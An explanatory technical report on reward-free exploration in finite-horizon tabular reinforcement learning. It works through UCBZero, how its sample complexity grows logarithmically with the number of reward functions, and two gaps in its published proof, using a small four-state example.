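# Optimistic exploration for reward-free reinforcement learning in finite environments: how the cost depends on the number of reward functions

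## What does it mean to explore without a reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, collects a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many attempts, it looks for a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. The reward normally also guides exploration, because the agent soon stops visiting states that seem to give little reward. In reward-free exploration, the agent first moves through an unknown environment without a reward and records only which actions led to which states. It then receives one or more reward functions and must act well under each without collecting more data.

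The central question is how many attempts this takes, and how that number grows with the number of reward functions. Theorists can answer much of this question mathematically for tabular environments, which have finitely many states and actions.

### The environment and its notation

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process, with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. An agent that takes action a in state s at step h moves to state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state, action and step, not on earlier states or actions. A reward function r assigns a number rₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1 to each state, action and step, so the total reward in an episode is at most H. The agent does not know the transition probabilities P.

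A policy π is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, for every state and step. Its value Vₕ(s) is the reward it earns on average from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. The action-value Qₕ(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a. For the best possible policy these numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their textbook treatment:

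Qₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a) Vₕ₊₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

Vₕ(s) = the largest Qₕ(s,a) over all actions a

All values are zero after the last step, H, so anyone who knows P and r can compute the optimal values backwards from step H to step 1. Taking the maximising action in each state at each step gives an optimal policy. The same procedure computes the value of a fixed policy if it uses that policy's action instead of the maximising one.

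A learner has only estimates of P, so it aims for a policy that is ε-optimal, meaning that its value at the start of an episode is at most ε below the optimal value. The sample complexity of a method is the number of exploration episodes it needs to produce such a policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses a four-state environment that is small enough to work through by hand. A simplified version has two actions and H = 6. The agent starts in a waiting state W, where one action keeps it in W and the other moves it to a choice state C. At step 3 both actions move it to C, so it arrives there at step 2, 3 or 4. In C it goes left or right, and either action leads to a good state G or a bad state B with probability 1/2 each, except that going right at step 3 leads to G with probability 0.7. The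 agent cannot leave G or B. The reward is 1 at each of steps 5 and 6 if the agent is in G, and 0 otherwise.

We work backwards from G, which is worth 2 to an agent that arrives by step 5. Going right from C at step 3 is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and every other choice in C is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The optimal policy waits once, moves on at step 2, goes right at step 3 and earns 1.4 on average. A policy that always misses this combination earns 1, which is 0.4 less. Any policy is therefore good enough if ε is 0.5, but the agent has to find this combination if ε is 0.1.

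If the reward moves from G to B, the agent should no longer go right at step 3, even though the environment is the same. It also needs different data. An agent that seeks G can drop an action once that action looks clearly worse than 0.7. It then never learns whether the action reaches B with probability 0.5 or 0.6, which an agent seeking B would need to know.

### Exploration first, planning later

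*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalized exploration without a reward as a protocol with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes. It chooses a policy before each episode based on the data so far, and records states and actions but no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data, without interacting with the environment again. Only the exploration episodes count towards the sample complexity.

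Exploring without a reward is useful because engineers rarely write down the right reward function at the first attempt. They try one, watch what the agent does, adjust the reward and train again. A method that collects fresh data each time has to repeat the exploration in full after every adjustment. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add the case of recommendation systems, where operators keep tuning the balance between several conflicting objectives.

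The idea of exploring everything predates 2020. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, also covers the state space when it runs without a reward. But Ridel and Cohen (2026) report in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that R-max needs on the order of H¹¹S²A/ε³ episodes, which is impractical for all but tiny problems.

Good coverage can include much less data on some states than on others. Some states are hard to reach under any policy, so no method can collect much data there. This does little harm, because a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes contributes almost nothing to the value of any policy, whatever the reward. Jin and colleagues build their analysis on this observation and require thorough data only on states that some policy reaches with appreciable probability.

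### In full or in samples, before or after

Papers on this subject differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The agent may eventually receive the whole reward function or only noisy samples of it. Papers also differ in when someone chooses the function, either before exploration begins or possibly after inspecting the data.

A recommendation system might observe clicks and viewing times along with each transition, but never the expected rewards. Jin and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because data that cover every important state and action will also contain enough samples to estimate the reward. Zhang and colleagues agree for a single task but not for many. One reward function adds about SA unknown numbers to the roughly S²A unknown transition probabilities, but N reward functions add about NSA. With enough tasks, the samples for some of them will be misleading by chance. The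 problem is therefore minor when N is small but not when N is large.

The timing matters for a different reason, which can be explained with Hoeffding's inequality, the most common tool in this field. By this inequality, the average of n independent draws between 0 and 1 lies within w of its true mean, except with probability at most 2·exp(−2nw²). To estimate one probability to within 0.1, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, 185 draws suffice. The example environment has six such probabilities, one for each action and arrival time in C. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each estimate is therefore allowed a sixth of that, and 275 draws per estimate are enough. For 600 estimates, 505 draws each suffice. The number of draws per estimate less than doubles when the number of estimates increases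 a hundredfold, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates.

The same arithmetic works for reward functions. Each has its own optimal values, and planning requires an estimate of the average next-step value for each state, action and step. Covering N reward functions multiplies the number of averages by N and therefore adds a log N term. The list of value functions must be independent of the data, a condition that Chen and colleagues include in their version of the inequality.

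A reward function chosen after the data is collected can depend on the sampling errors in that data. Suppose an action leads to any of a thousand states with equal probability. In a finite sample, some states turn up too often and others too rarely. A reward function fixed beforehand picks up errors of both signs, which largely cancel. One chosen afterward could assign 1 to exactly the states that turned up too often and 0 to the rest, so that all the errors add up in the same direction. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2022), in *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call the first kind of reward oblivious and the second adversarial. Protecting against adversarial rewards makes the amount of data needed scale with S² instead of S, where S is the number of states.

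The two guarantees also differ in which failures δ covers. When the reward function is fixed in advance, δ bounds the probability that the agent fails on that function. In the reward-free setting, δ bounds the probability that the agent fails on at least one of all possible reward functions.

The table below lists the relevant settings. The last row is a closely related setting from *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), where the agent knows all the reward functions from the start and may use them to direct its exploration.

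| Setting | What the agent learns about the reward | When someone chooses the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-free | Any function, in full, after exploration | At any time, even after seeing the data |
| Reward-agnostic | A function from a finite class, in full, after exploration | Before exploration |
| Task-agnostic | Samples for each of N tasks, attached to the collected data | Before exploration |
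| Multi-reward | All functions, in full, before exploration | Before exploration |

The literature uses these names much less consistently. Wu and colleagues use "task-agnostic" for the setting with a single oblivious reward that the agent receives in full, which is listed in the table as reward-agnostic. Ridel and Cohen classify the result of Zhang and colleagues as "reward-agnostic", although Zhang and colleagues gave their agent only samples. Chen and colleagues use "reward-free" and "reward-agnostic" for the same problem.

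The distinction between these settings matters because each kind of result carries over in only one direction. An agent that has the full reward function can draw samples from it, so a method for the task-agnostic setting also works in the reward-agnostic one. A reward-free method works there too, since it handles every reward function. Lower bounds, which give the minimum number of episodes any method needs, carry over in the opposite direction. A lower bound for the reward-agnostic setting also applies to the two harder settings, but one whose proof relies on noisy reward samples may not hold once the agent sees the full function. Comparing an upper bound with a lower bound therefore requires checking how each setting is defined rather than relying on its name.

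### Optimism, with one reward

The methods in this report build on optimistic exploration, which was developed for ordinary problems with a single reward. A simpler way to explore is to follow the policy that looks best and occasionally take a random action, but this can take a number of episodes exponential in H, as Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) recall in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*. For example, if reaching the reward takes a dozen correct choices in a row, random actions will almost never get all of them right.

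An optimistic agent explores by acting as if each uncertain quantity had the highest value that the data still allow, rather than by relying on chance. The principle goes back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 on slot machines with unknown payouts. In this setting, the player adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to each machine's average payout, where n is the number of times that machine has been played, and then plays the machine with the largest sum. A machine can have a large sum because it pays well or because the player has hardly tried it. Each play shrinks the machine's bonus, so a poor machine soon no longer has the largest sum.

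UCB-VI, which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2017, carries this over to Markov decision processes. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound value iteration". After each episode the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its visit counts, and then works backwards through the Bellman equations with a bonus added at every step:

estimated Qₕ(s,a) = the smaller of H and [rₕ(s,a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) · estimated Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₕ(s,a)]

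Here P̂ is the empirical model, meaning the estimated transition probabilities. The simplest bonus bₕ(s,a) is of order H/√n, where n is the number of visits to state s and action a at step h, because the next-step value can be anything between 0 and H and Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of that size. The agent then follows the policy that maximises the estimated Q. In the example, an action in C with four visits has a bonus ten times as large as an action with 400. The backward recursion passes this bonus on to W, so the agent plans ahead and waits for the right moment to try a rarely tested action, which an agent acting at random does not do.

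The proof starts from the fact that, if the bonuses are large enough, no estimate falls below the true optimal value. The agent's loss in an episode is then at most its overestimate, which is roughly the sum of the bonuses along its path. Over n visits to one combination of state, action and step, bonuses of H/√n add up to about 2H√n. K episodes make HK visits to the SAH such combinations, and the total bonus is largest when these visits are spread evenly, which gives about 2H²√(SAK). Dividing by K bounds the average loss per episode, which drops below ε after roughly H⁴SA/ε² episodes. A policy drawn at random from the K policies used has that same loss on average, so the agent can return it.

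This count is too large by a factor of H. The bonus is computed as if the next-step value varied over its full range at every step, which is impossible because the total reward in an episode never exceeds H. Chen and colleagues show that the variances along an episode add up to at most H² on average, whereas the crude calculation allows H³. A bonus based on the observed variance therefore reduces the leading term to H³SA/ε². For UCB-VI, that figure holds only when K exceeds about S³AH³. For smaller K, a low-order term, which grows more slowly as ε shrinks, can exceed the leading term. A later refinement, MVP, removed this restriction.

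But the sharper bonus depends on the values, and hence on the reward. The crude bonus depends only on a visit count, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so an agent that has never seen a reward can still compute it.

### What one reward costs

The baseline for the results below is the amount of data an agent needs to learn a near-optimal policy for one reward function that it sees from the start. The rates below leave out constants and logarithms. They depend on whether the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode (stationary) or may differ from step to step.

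For stationary transitions, the rate is H²SA/ε². Dann and Brunskill (2015) proved in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that no method can do better, and gave a method within a factor of S of this rate. UCB-VI later matched the rate for small ε. For non-stationary transitions, the rate is H³SA/ε². Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved the lower bound, and both MVP and UCB-VI with the variance-based bonus match it.

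The four-state environment shows where the extra H comes from. In the hard version, the agent collects reward in G for a number of steps proportional to H. If the special action raises the chance of reaching G by η, finding it increases the expected total reward by about ηH, so the agent has to detect an η of order ε/H. Telling a coin with a bias that small from a fair one takes around H²/ε² tosses, and the agent gets only one toss per episode because it passes through C once.

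The special action works only at one particular step, so the agent has to test each of the A actions at each of about H steps, which makes about HA coins. If the action worked at every step, the agent could pool its data from all arrival times and would have only A coins to test. Replacing C with a branching tree whose number of endpoints is proportional to S brings in more states and raises these counts to about HSA and SA. Multiplying each count by H²/ε² gives the two rates.

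The extra factor also follows from how states are counted. When transitions change with the step, each state effectively counts as a different state at each step, so S becomes SH. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues make the same adjustment when they compare earlier results with their own. This multiplies the cumulative loss over a given number of episodes by √H, and therefore the number of episodes needed by H.

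Two practices in the literature can distort comparisons with this baseline. Some papers cap the total reward of an episode at 1, whereas the convention here allows up to 1 per step. Dividing all rewards by H also divides ε by H, so H³SA/ε² becomes HSA/ε² although the problem is the same. Other papers mix stationary and step-dependent transitions. Zhang and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues in the reward-free paper, define transitions that may change with the step but quote the stationary bound H²SA/ε² for a single reward. This overstates by a factor of H how much more data exploration without a reward needs than learning with a single reward.

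With N reward functions, the plain approach is to run a single-reward method N times, which takes N·H³SA/ε² episodes. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), reward-free exploration requires one extra factor of S in the number of episodes upfront. By that account, exploring once for every possible reward takes fewer episodes than separate runs when there are more reward functions than states.

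## How does UCBZero explore with the reward set to zero?

Zhang and colleagues proposed UCBZero for the task-agnostic setting. It adapts UCB-H by removing the reward from the exploration phase. UCB-H is a single-reward form of Q-learning that Jin, Bubeck and colleagues analysed in 2018.

### The parent method, UCB-H

Q-learning stores one number Qₕ(s,a) for each state, action and step, and adjusts it after each visit. Unlike UCB-VI, it keeps no model of the transition probabilities, so it stores about SAH numbers instead of the roughly S²AH that a model needs.

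Suppose the agent takes action a in state s at step h for the t-th time, collects reward r and lands in state s′. UCB-H then makes this update:

new Qₕ(s,a) = (1 − αₜ) · old Qₕ(s,a) + αₜ · [r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₜ]

αₜ = (H+1)/(H+t)

bₜ = c·√(H³ι/t), with ι = log(SAHK/δ)

Here Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the smaller of H and the largest entry for s′ at the next step. After the last step it is 0. The constant c does not depend on the environment, and K is the number of episodes. Every entry starts at H, the highest total reward possible, and the agent always takes the action with the largest entry.

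The learning rate αₜ equals 1 on the first visit, so the first update completely replaces the starting value H. Afterwards αₜ is roughly H/t, compared with 1/t for an ordinary average, so recent visits get more weight. With H = 6, the last 100 of 600 visits carry 72 per cent of the weight. Recent visits are more useful because Vₕ₊₁(s′) is itself an estimate that starts far too high and improves over time. An ordinary average would give the early, inflated values as much weight as later ones, and the inflation at each step would carry over to the step before it. With αₜ, an error grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H when it passes from one step to the step before, and by a factor of less than 2.72 over all H steps.

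Only about the last t/H visits count, which makes the average noisier. Its sampling error is of order H·√(H/t) instead of H/√t, so the bonus contains H³ instead of H². A bonus larger by a factor of √H raises the number of episodes by a factor of H. UCB-H therefore needs about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, while UCB-VI with its simplest bonus needs H⁴SA/ε².

### What changes when the reward is zero

The exploration phase of UCBZero goes as follows.

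1. Set every entry Q̄ₕ(s,a) to H and every visit count to 0.
2. At each step, take the action with the largest entry in the current state and observe the next state s′.
3. Raise the visit count of that action by one, to t, and look up V̄ₕ₊₁(s′), the smaller of H and the largest entry for s′ at the next step.
4. Replace Q̄ₕ(s,a) by (1 − αₜ) · Q̄ₕ(s,a) + αₜ · [V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) + 2bₜ].
5. After K episodes, return the recorded states and actions.

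The learning rate is the same as in UCB-H. The reward has gone, the bonus counts double, and its formula now includes the number of tasks N:

bₜ = c·√(H³(log N + ι)/t)

The bars mark the pseudo-values. Without rewards, every policy has a value of exactly 0, so the entries in the table consist entirely of overestimation. A large entry means the action leads, perhaps several steps later, to states where the agent has little data. The agent reaches those states by following the largest entries.

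The second phase runs once for each task. It replays the recorded episodes in their original order, with that task's sampled rewards attached, and applies the UCB-H update to a new Q-table. This phase uses a bonus of bₜ, while exploration uses 2bₜ. The extra bₜ leaves room for the sampling error of any single task, and the proof that the required number of exploration episodes grows only with log N relies on it.

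Before each replayed episode, the algorithm saves the greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest entry in every state. The agent never plays these policies during the replay, since the actions in the data are already fixed. For the task, the algorithm outputs one of the K saved policies at random because, as with UCB-VI, the analysis bounds only their average loss.

Both N and K appear in the bonus, so the user has to choose them before exploration begins. The guarantee does not cover more than N tasks, but overestimating N does little harm. In the four-state example, with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, ι is about 16, and raising N from 10 to 1,000 makes every bonus about 12 per cent larger.

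### The first episodes by hand

We can trace the exploration phase in the four-state example if we shorten the episode to two steps, so that H = 2. The agent starts in W. If it stays, it is in W at step 2, and if it moves on, it is in C. It then takes one more action, either staying or moving on in W, or going left or right in C, and the episode ends. The learning rates for the first four visits are 1, 3/4, 3/5 and 1/2. We choose c so that 2bₜ = 1/√t, and we break ties in favor of staying in W and going left in C.

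In episode 1 all entries are 2, so the agent stays. W at step 2 has pseudo-value 2 and the bonus is 1, so the entry for staying at step 1 becomes 3. At step 2 the agent stays again. Nothing follows the last step, so the entry for staying at step 2 becomes 1, the bonus alone.

At step 1 of episode 2, the agent stays because the value of staying is 3 and the value of moving on is 2. The value of staying then becomes 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × (2 + 0.71) = 2.78. At step 2 the agent moves on, since that action is untried and still has the value 2. This value also drops to 1 after the update.

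By episode 3, the value of W at step 2 is only 1, so the update at step 1 gives 2/5 × 2.78 + 3/5 × (1 + 0.58) = 2.06. One more visit lowers this value to 1.78. Moving on still has the value 2, so the agent enters C for the first time in episode 5. The table shows the pseudo-values at the start of each episode.

| Episode | Staying at step 1 | Moving on at step 1 | W at step 2 | C at step 2 | Actions taken |
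|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | stay, stay |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | stay, move on |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2 | 1 | 2 | stay, stay |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2 | 1 | 2 | stay, move on |
| 5 | 1.78 | 2 | 0.78 | 2 | move on, left |

The agent goes to C because the bonuses in W at step 2 have shrunk, which has lowered the entry at step 1. Episodes 5 to 8 repeat the pattern in C. After eight episodes the agent has tried each of the four possible two-action sequences twice.

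The example also shows a weakness of UCBZero, which passes information back only one step per episode. A change at the last step therefore takes at least H − 1 episodes to reach the first step, whereas UCB-VI passes it back through all the steps in a single backward calculation.

The other weakness is that the agent repeats its first choice for a while. The algorithm caps V̄ at H but not the entries Q̄, so an action's entry can rise above H after the first visit, and the agent then chooses that action again over an untried one. This phase is long when the bonuses are as large as the theory requires. With H = 6, N = 10, c = 1 and the other numbers as before, 2bₜ stays above H for about 440 visits. Until the agent has taken every action in a state about that often, the state keeps the pseudo-value H, so at earlier steps the agent cannot distinguish it from an unexplored state.

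### Why the bonus may depend only on counts

UCBZero's bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is valid without a reward because the next-step value lies between 0 and H for every reward function.

Sharper single-reward methods instead use variance-based bonuses derived from Bernstein's inequality. UCB-B, the second method of Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, tracks the variance of V over the next states seen so far and makes the bonus smaller when this variance is small. For small ε, this reduces the number of episodes needed from H⁵SA/ε² to H⁴SA/ε².

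The four-state example shows how much this variance depends on the reward. When only G gives a reward, going left in C leads to a next-step value of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is 1. When G and B give the same reward, the variance is 0, and the agent hardly needs to test the action. An agent that has not seen the reward cannot know which case applies.

Using the variance of the pseudo-values instead does not solve the problem. Once the agent has explored G and B equally well, their pseudo-values are equal and this variance is 0, but the next reward function may give reward only in G. The bonus for going left would then have shrunk too early.

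Zhang and colleagues suggest that zero-reward versions of UCB-B or UCB-Advantage might need fewer episodes than UCBZero. UCB-Advantage is a later model-free method whose cumulative loss matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). A zero-reward version of either method would need another way to control the variance for rewards it has not seen. The later method RF-Express does this with a bonus that shrinks as 1/n. The problem does not arise when the agent knows the reward functions from the start, because it can compute a separate variance-based bonus for each one during exploration, as Chen and Zhang do.

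### How often the agent visits each state

The cost bound for UCBZero says that the final policies are good, but little about the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore also prove a lower limit on the number of visits. Let δₕ(s) be the greatest probability with which any policy reaches state s at step h. (This is unrelated to δ, the tolerated probability of failure.) After K episodes, with high probability, the agent has taken every action a in state s at step h at least this many times, up to a constant factor:

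K · δₕ(s)² / (H²SA)

The proof bounds the sum of the pseudo-values at the start of all K episodes from below and above. If the agent has taken some action in s only t times, then s has a pseudo-value of at least bₜ, or H if that is smaller. Some policy reaches s with probability δₕ(s), so the pseudo-value at the start of every episode is at least δₕ(s) times that amount. The same analysis that bounds the loss of UCB-H shows that the K starting pseudo-values add up to at most about √(H⁵SAKι). K times the lower bound can't exceed this total, and solving that inequality for t gives the formula.

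This argument works only if K is large enough to rule out a bonus above H. The proof gives a threshold of about H³SAι/δₕ(s), but the inequality it uses requires δₕ(s)² in the denominator. At the corrected threshold, the formula guarantees about Hι visits. The proof does not establish the formula for smaller K.

The guarantee is weak for states that are hard to reach because it depends on the square of the probability of reaching them. If the best policy reaches a state with probability 0.1, the guaranteed number of visits is a hundredth of the number for a state that the agent can always reach. For the exploration method that Jin and colleagues designed for the reward-free setting, the guarantee is proportional to the probability itself, so the fraction is a tenth. Both guarantees are lower bounds, and the actual counts may be much higher.

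### From the data to a model

In a second theorem, Zhang and colleagues estimate each transition probability Pₕ(s′|s,a) to within ε/δₕ(s) after about H⁵SAι/ε² episodes. They run the second phase of UCBZero on two invented tasks rather than counting transitions. One task gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes action a in s at step h and lands in s′, so its optimal value is δₕ(s) · Pₕ(s′|s,a). The other gives a reward of 1 for being in s at step h, so its optimal value is δₕ(s). Dividing the first estimated value by the second gives the estimate of the transition probability.

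In the four-state example, the agent can always reach C at step 3, and going right from there leads to G with probability 0.7, so the two optimal values are 0.7 and 1. If each estimate is too high by at most 0.05, their ratio lies between 0.67 and 0.75. If the agent could reach C with probability at most 0.1, the values would be 0.07 and 0.1, and the theorem would allow an error of 0.5 in the ratio. Such an estimate is nearly useless, but it also matters less, because no policy would reach C at step 3 in more than a tenth of episodes. Covering all transitions takes HS²A tasks of the first kind, which at most doubles the logarithm in the number of episodes required.

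Zhang and colleagues conclude that UCBZero's success probably does not depend on using Q-learning in both phases, and that any method that plans from a fixed data set could replace it after exploration. The obvious method estimates each transition probability by the observed frequency and then solves the Bellman equations for the given reward. Jin and colleagues plan this way and allow any solver. UCBZero's visit guarantee supports the idea. H⁵SAι/ε² episodes guarantee about H³ι·δₕ(s)²/ε² visits, so the error of each frequency is also of order ε/δₕ(s) or smaller, by Hoeffding's inequality.

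However, errors in individual probabilities add up, which weakens this conclusion. An error of ε/δₕ(s) in the probability of each of S possible next states, with values up to H, can shift the estimated value of an action by SHε/δₕ(s). A policy reaches s with probability at most δₕ(s), so each pair of state and step adds up to SHε to the error in the policy's value, and all SH pairs together add up to S²H²ε. Another planner will therefore succeed with enough data, but the two theorems do not show that it can do so with as few episodes as UCBZero's own second phase.

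### ZeroRMAX, an earlier form of the idea

Replacing the reward with a measure of novelty also works with R-max, the 2002 method mentioned above. Jin and colleagues analyse one such variant, ZeroRMAX. It counts a state as known at a given step once the agent has tried every action there at least m times. Before each episode, it builds a model in which known states give a reward of 0 and follow the estimated transitions. Unknown states give a reward of 1 per step and keep the agent there until the episode ends. The agent then follows the optimal policy for this model, which takes it towards unknown states. After exploration, the planner picks an episode at random and uses that episode's model with the real reward.

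The agent is therefore drawn equally to all states with fewer than m visits and not at all to the rest, whereas UCBZero's bonus declines gradually. The analysis of ZeroRMAX sets m at about SH⁸/ε² and requires the chance of running into an unknown state to fall to about ε/H³. The number of episodes is then about mSA divided by that chance, which gives the H¹¹S²A/ε³ that Ridel and Cohen quote for R-max. The number of episodes also grows in proportion to 1/δ, because the randomly chosen episode must be unlikely to have a bad model. Tolerating a 5 per cent chance of failure therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 20, whereas in UCBZero δ appears only inside a logarithm.

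The comparison slightly favours UCBZero, because ZeroRMAX's guarantee covers every possible reward function and UCBZero's covers only N tasks. This difference accounts for one factor of S in the gap. Ignoring logarithms and the factor 1/δ, the remaining gap is H⁶/ε, or about 470,000 for H = 6 and ε = 0.1. These figures compare proven bounds, and ZeroRMAX may need fewer episodes than its bound.

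## How does UCBZero's cost depend on the number of reward functions?

Zhang and colleagues state that UCBZero finds an ε-optimal policy for each of N tasks, with a total failure probability of at most δ, after this many exploration episodes, up to a constant factor:

(log N + ι) · H⁵SA/ε², with ι = log(SAHK/δ)

For N = 1 this is the cost of UCB-H, which receives rewards during exploration. The cost depends on N only through a logarithm. The proof compares the error on each task with the pseudo-value, sums the pseudo-values over all episodes and converts the sum into one policy per task. The comparison step has a gap that remains in the published version. Logarithmic growth in N is still achievable, because a later algorithm, VI-Zero, attains it with a proof that avoids the gap.

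### One inequality for all tasks

For one of the tasks, let Qₕᵏ(s,a) be an entry of the table that UCBZero builds in its second phase, at the start of replayed episode k. Let πₖ be the greedy policy for this table, and let Qₕ(s,a; πₖ) be the true action-value of that policy. The pseudo-value Q̄ₕᵏ(s,a) comes from the exploration table at the start of the same episode. According to the comparison lemma, with probability at least 1 − δ,

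Qₕᵏ(s,a) − Qₕ(s,a; πₖ) ≤ Q̄ₕᵏ(s,a)

for all states, actions, steps, episodes and tasks at once. The left side is the amount by which the task's table overrates the policy. The right side does not depend on the task at all. If the lemma holds, an agent that has driven its pseudo-values down has therefore also limited its error on every task, including tasks that played no part in the exploration.

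The lemma is plausible because the two tables go through the same visits in the same order with the same learning rates. At each visit, the error in the task's table becomes a weighted average of its old value and the sum of the next step's error, the bonus bₜ and a sampling error. The sampling error comes from randomness in the next states and the sampled rewards. The exploration table averages in the next pseudo-value plus a bonus of 2bₜ. If the next step's error is no larger than the next pseudo-value, the exploration table has at least an extra bₜ in its update, which has to cover the sampling error.

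The number of tasks, N, enters the proof through the bound on sampling error, which uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. This inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums in which each term may depend on earlier ones, provided that each has mean zero given everything before it. (The running total of such terms is called a martingale.) The proof allows each combination of state, action, step, visit count and task a failure probability of δ/(SAHKN), so the total failure probability is at most δ by the union bound. With this allowance, the sampling error after t visits stays below the bonus bₜ = c·√(H³(log N + ι)/t).

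### Adding up the pseudo-values

After t visits, an entry of the exploration table is a weighted average of the t updates it has received. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the weighted average of the bonuses is at most twice the latest bonus, so it is at most 4bₜ in UCBZero. They also prove that the weights a single update receives in all later averages add up to exactly 1 + 1/H.

Three terms contribute to the sum of the pseudo-values of the states that the agent visits at step h over all K episodes. Untried actions keep their starting value H, and the agent can try at most SA of them, so they contribute at most SAH. The pseudo-values at step h + 1 contribute at most (1 + 1/H) times their sum. The bonuses contribute most when the K visits are spread evenly over the SA state-action pairs, and even then they add up to at most 8c·√(H³(log N + ι)·SAK).

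Working back from step H to step 1 repeats this H times, and the factors of 1 + 1/H multiply to less than e ≈ 2.72. The starting pseudo-values of all K episodes therefore add up to at most

e·H²SA + 8ec·√(H⁵(log N + ι)·SAK)

This holds with certainty, whatever states the environment produces. The corresponding step for UCB-H needs another martingale because it compares the table with the unknown values of the agent's policies. UCBZero doesn't need one because its reward is zero, so every policy's true value is known to be 0.

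### From a sum to one policy per task

The tables are optimistic, so V₁ᵏ(s₁), the task's estimate for the starting state, is at least the optimal value. The loss of πₖ is therefore at most the table's overestimate of the value of πₖ, which the comparison lemma bounds by the starting pseudo-value V̄₁ᵏ(s₁). Dividing the sum above by K shows that the average loss of the K policies is at most about 8ec·√((log N + ι)·H⁵SA/K). Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for K gives the stated number of episodes, with a constant of about 470c².

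UCBZero returns a mixture of the K policies, and a user who draws a new policy from it for every episode loses ε on average. Drawing one policy and keeping it is riskier. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues guarantee only that such a policy loses at most three times the average with probability at least 2/3. A user who keeps one policy for each of a thousand tasks may end up with several bad ones.

### What a thousand tasks cost

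For an environment with S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, ι is about 23.5. Going from one task to 1,000 adds 6.9 to ι, which raises the number of episodes required by about 29 per cent. (The number of episodes K also appears in ι, which adds roughly another percentage point.) A million tasks require about 59 per cent more episodes than one. Running UCB-H separately for each task would require 1,000 times as many episodes for 1,000 tasks as for one, and a million times as many for a million tasks.

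However, a million episodes would be far too few. Even with the constant set to 1, the bound on the average loss is 13.7, although no policy can collect a reward of more than 10. For ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 27 billion episodes. At that number, ι is about 34, and 1,000 tasks add only 21 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues give navigation as a typical use, where each task is to reach a given state at a given step. This makes SH tasks, or 200 in the example. Jin and colleagues' exploration method begins by running a single-reward algorithm separately for each of these 200 goals. One run of UCBZero would cover all of them but require an extra log(SH), which is 5.3 here.

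Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the case N = 1 that an agent does not necessarily learn faster by exploiting what it has learned about the reward. In their view, an agent needs to exploit mainly when it has to earn reward during learning. But the case N = 1 shows only that UCBZero and UCB-H have the same upper bound. The best single-reward methods use bonuses that depend on the reward and need only H³SA/ε² episodes. On an easy task, an agent that sees the reward can also skip regions that turn out to be useless.

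### Two gaps in the proof

The full proof of the comparison lemma is in the appendix of the preprint. It follows the UCB-H proof but replaces the optimal value function V* with the value function of πₖ, which makes two of the steps invalid.

The first problem is the use of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which requires each error to have mean zero given everything that has happened so far. The difference between the value V* of the next state and its expectation meets this requirement because V* depends only on the environment and the reward function. But the policy πₖ depends on the same episodes whose sampling errors the proof adds up. Suppose an action leads to states X and Y with equal probability but happens to lead to X more often. The agent then has more data on X, so πₖ is likely to act better there, which raises the value of X under πₖ. The state that came up too often therefore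 tends to have the higher value, and the errors no longer cancel. Choosing the reward function after seeing the data causes the same problem.

Making the bound hold for all possible value functions at once would solve the problem, but it would remove the advantage of having only a few tasks. A value function at a given step is a list of S numbers between 0 and H, so the logarithm of the number of functions in a fine grid is proportional to S. Replacing log N with log N plus a multiple of S leads to a rate of about H⁵S²A/ε², which Jin and colleagues already guarantee for any number of reward functions.

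The second problem is in the induction, which works backwards from the last step. An entry for step h contains estimates from earlier episodes. If one of them comes from episode j, the proof needs the pseudo-value in episode j to bound the difference between the task's estimate in that episode and the value of the current policy πₖ. But the induction hypothesis only bounds the difference between that estimate and the value of πⱼ, the greedy policy in episode j. The appendix changes from πₖ to πⱼ without giving a reason.

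This is a problem only because later policies can be worse than earlier ones. In the four-state environment, going right in C at step 3 is worth 1.4 and going left is worth 1. Policy πⱼ may go right, and unlucky outcomes may then make πₖ go left. The value of C is then 0.4 lower under πₖ than under πⱼ, and the proof does not account for this difference. A bound that holds for all value functions at once would not help either.

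Zhang and colleagues' NeurIPS version states the same lemma and theorem, and its proof contains both steps unchanged. The conference's meta-review calls the paper "precise & accurate" and does not mention either problem.

The proof therefore does not show that UCBZero's policies are ε-optimal after (log N + ι)·H⁵SA/ε² episodes. The lemma could still be true, and the theorem may well be true as stated. A better argument might prove the theorem.

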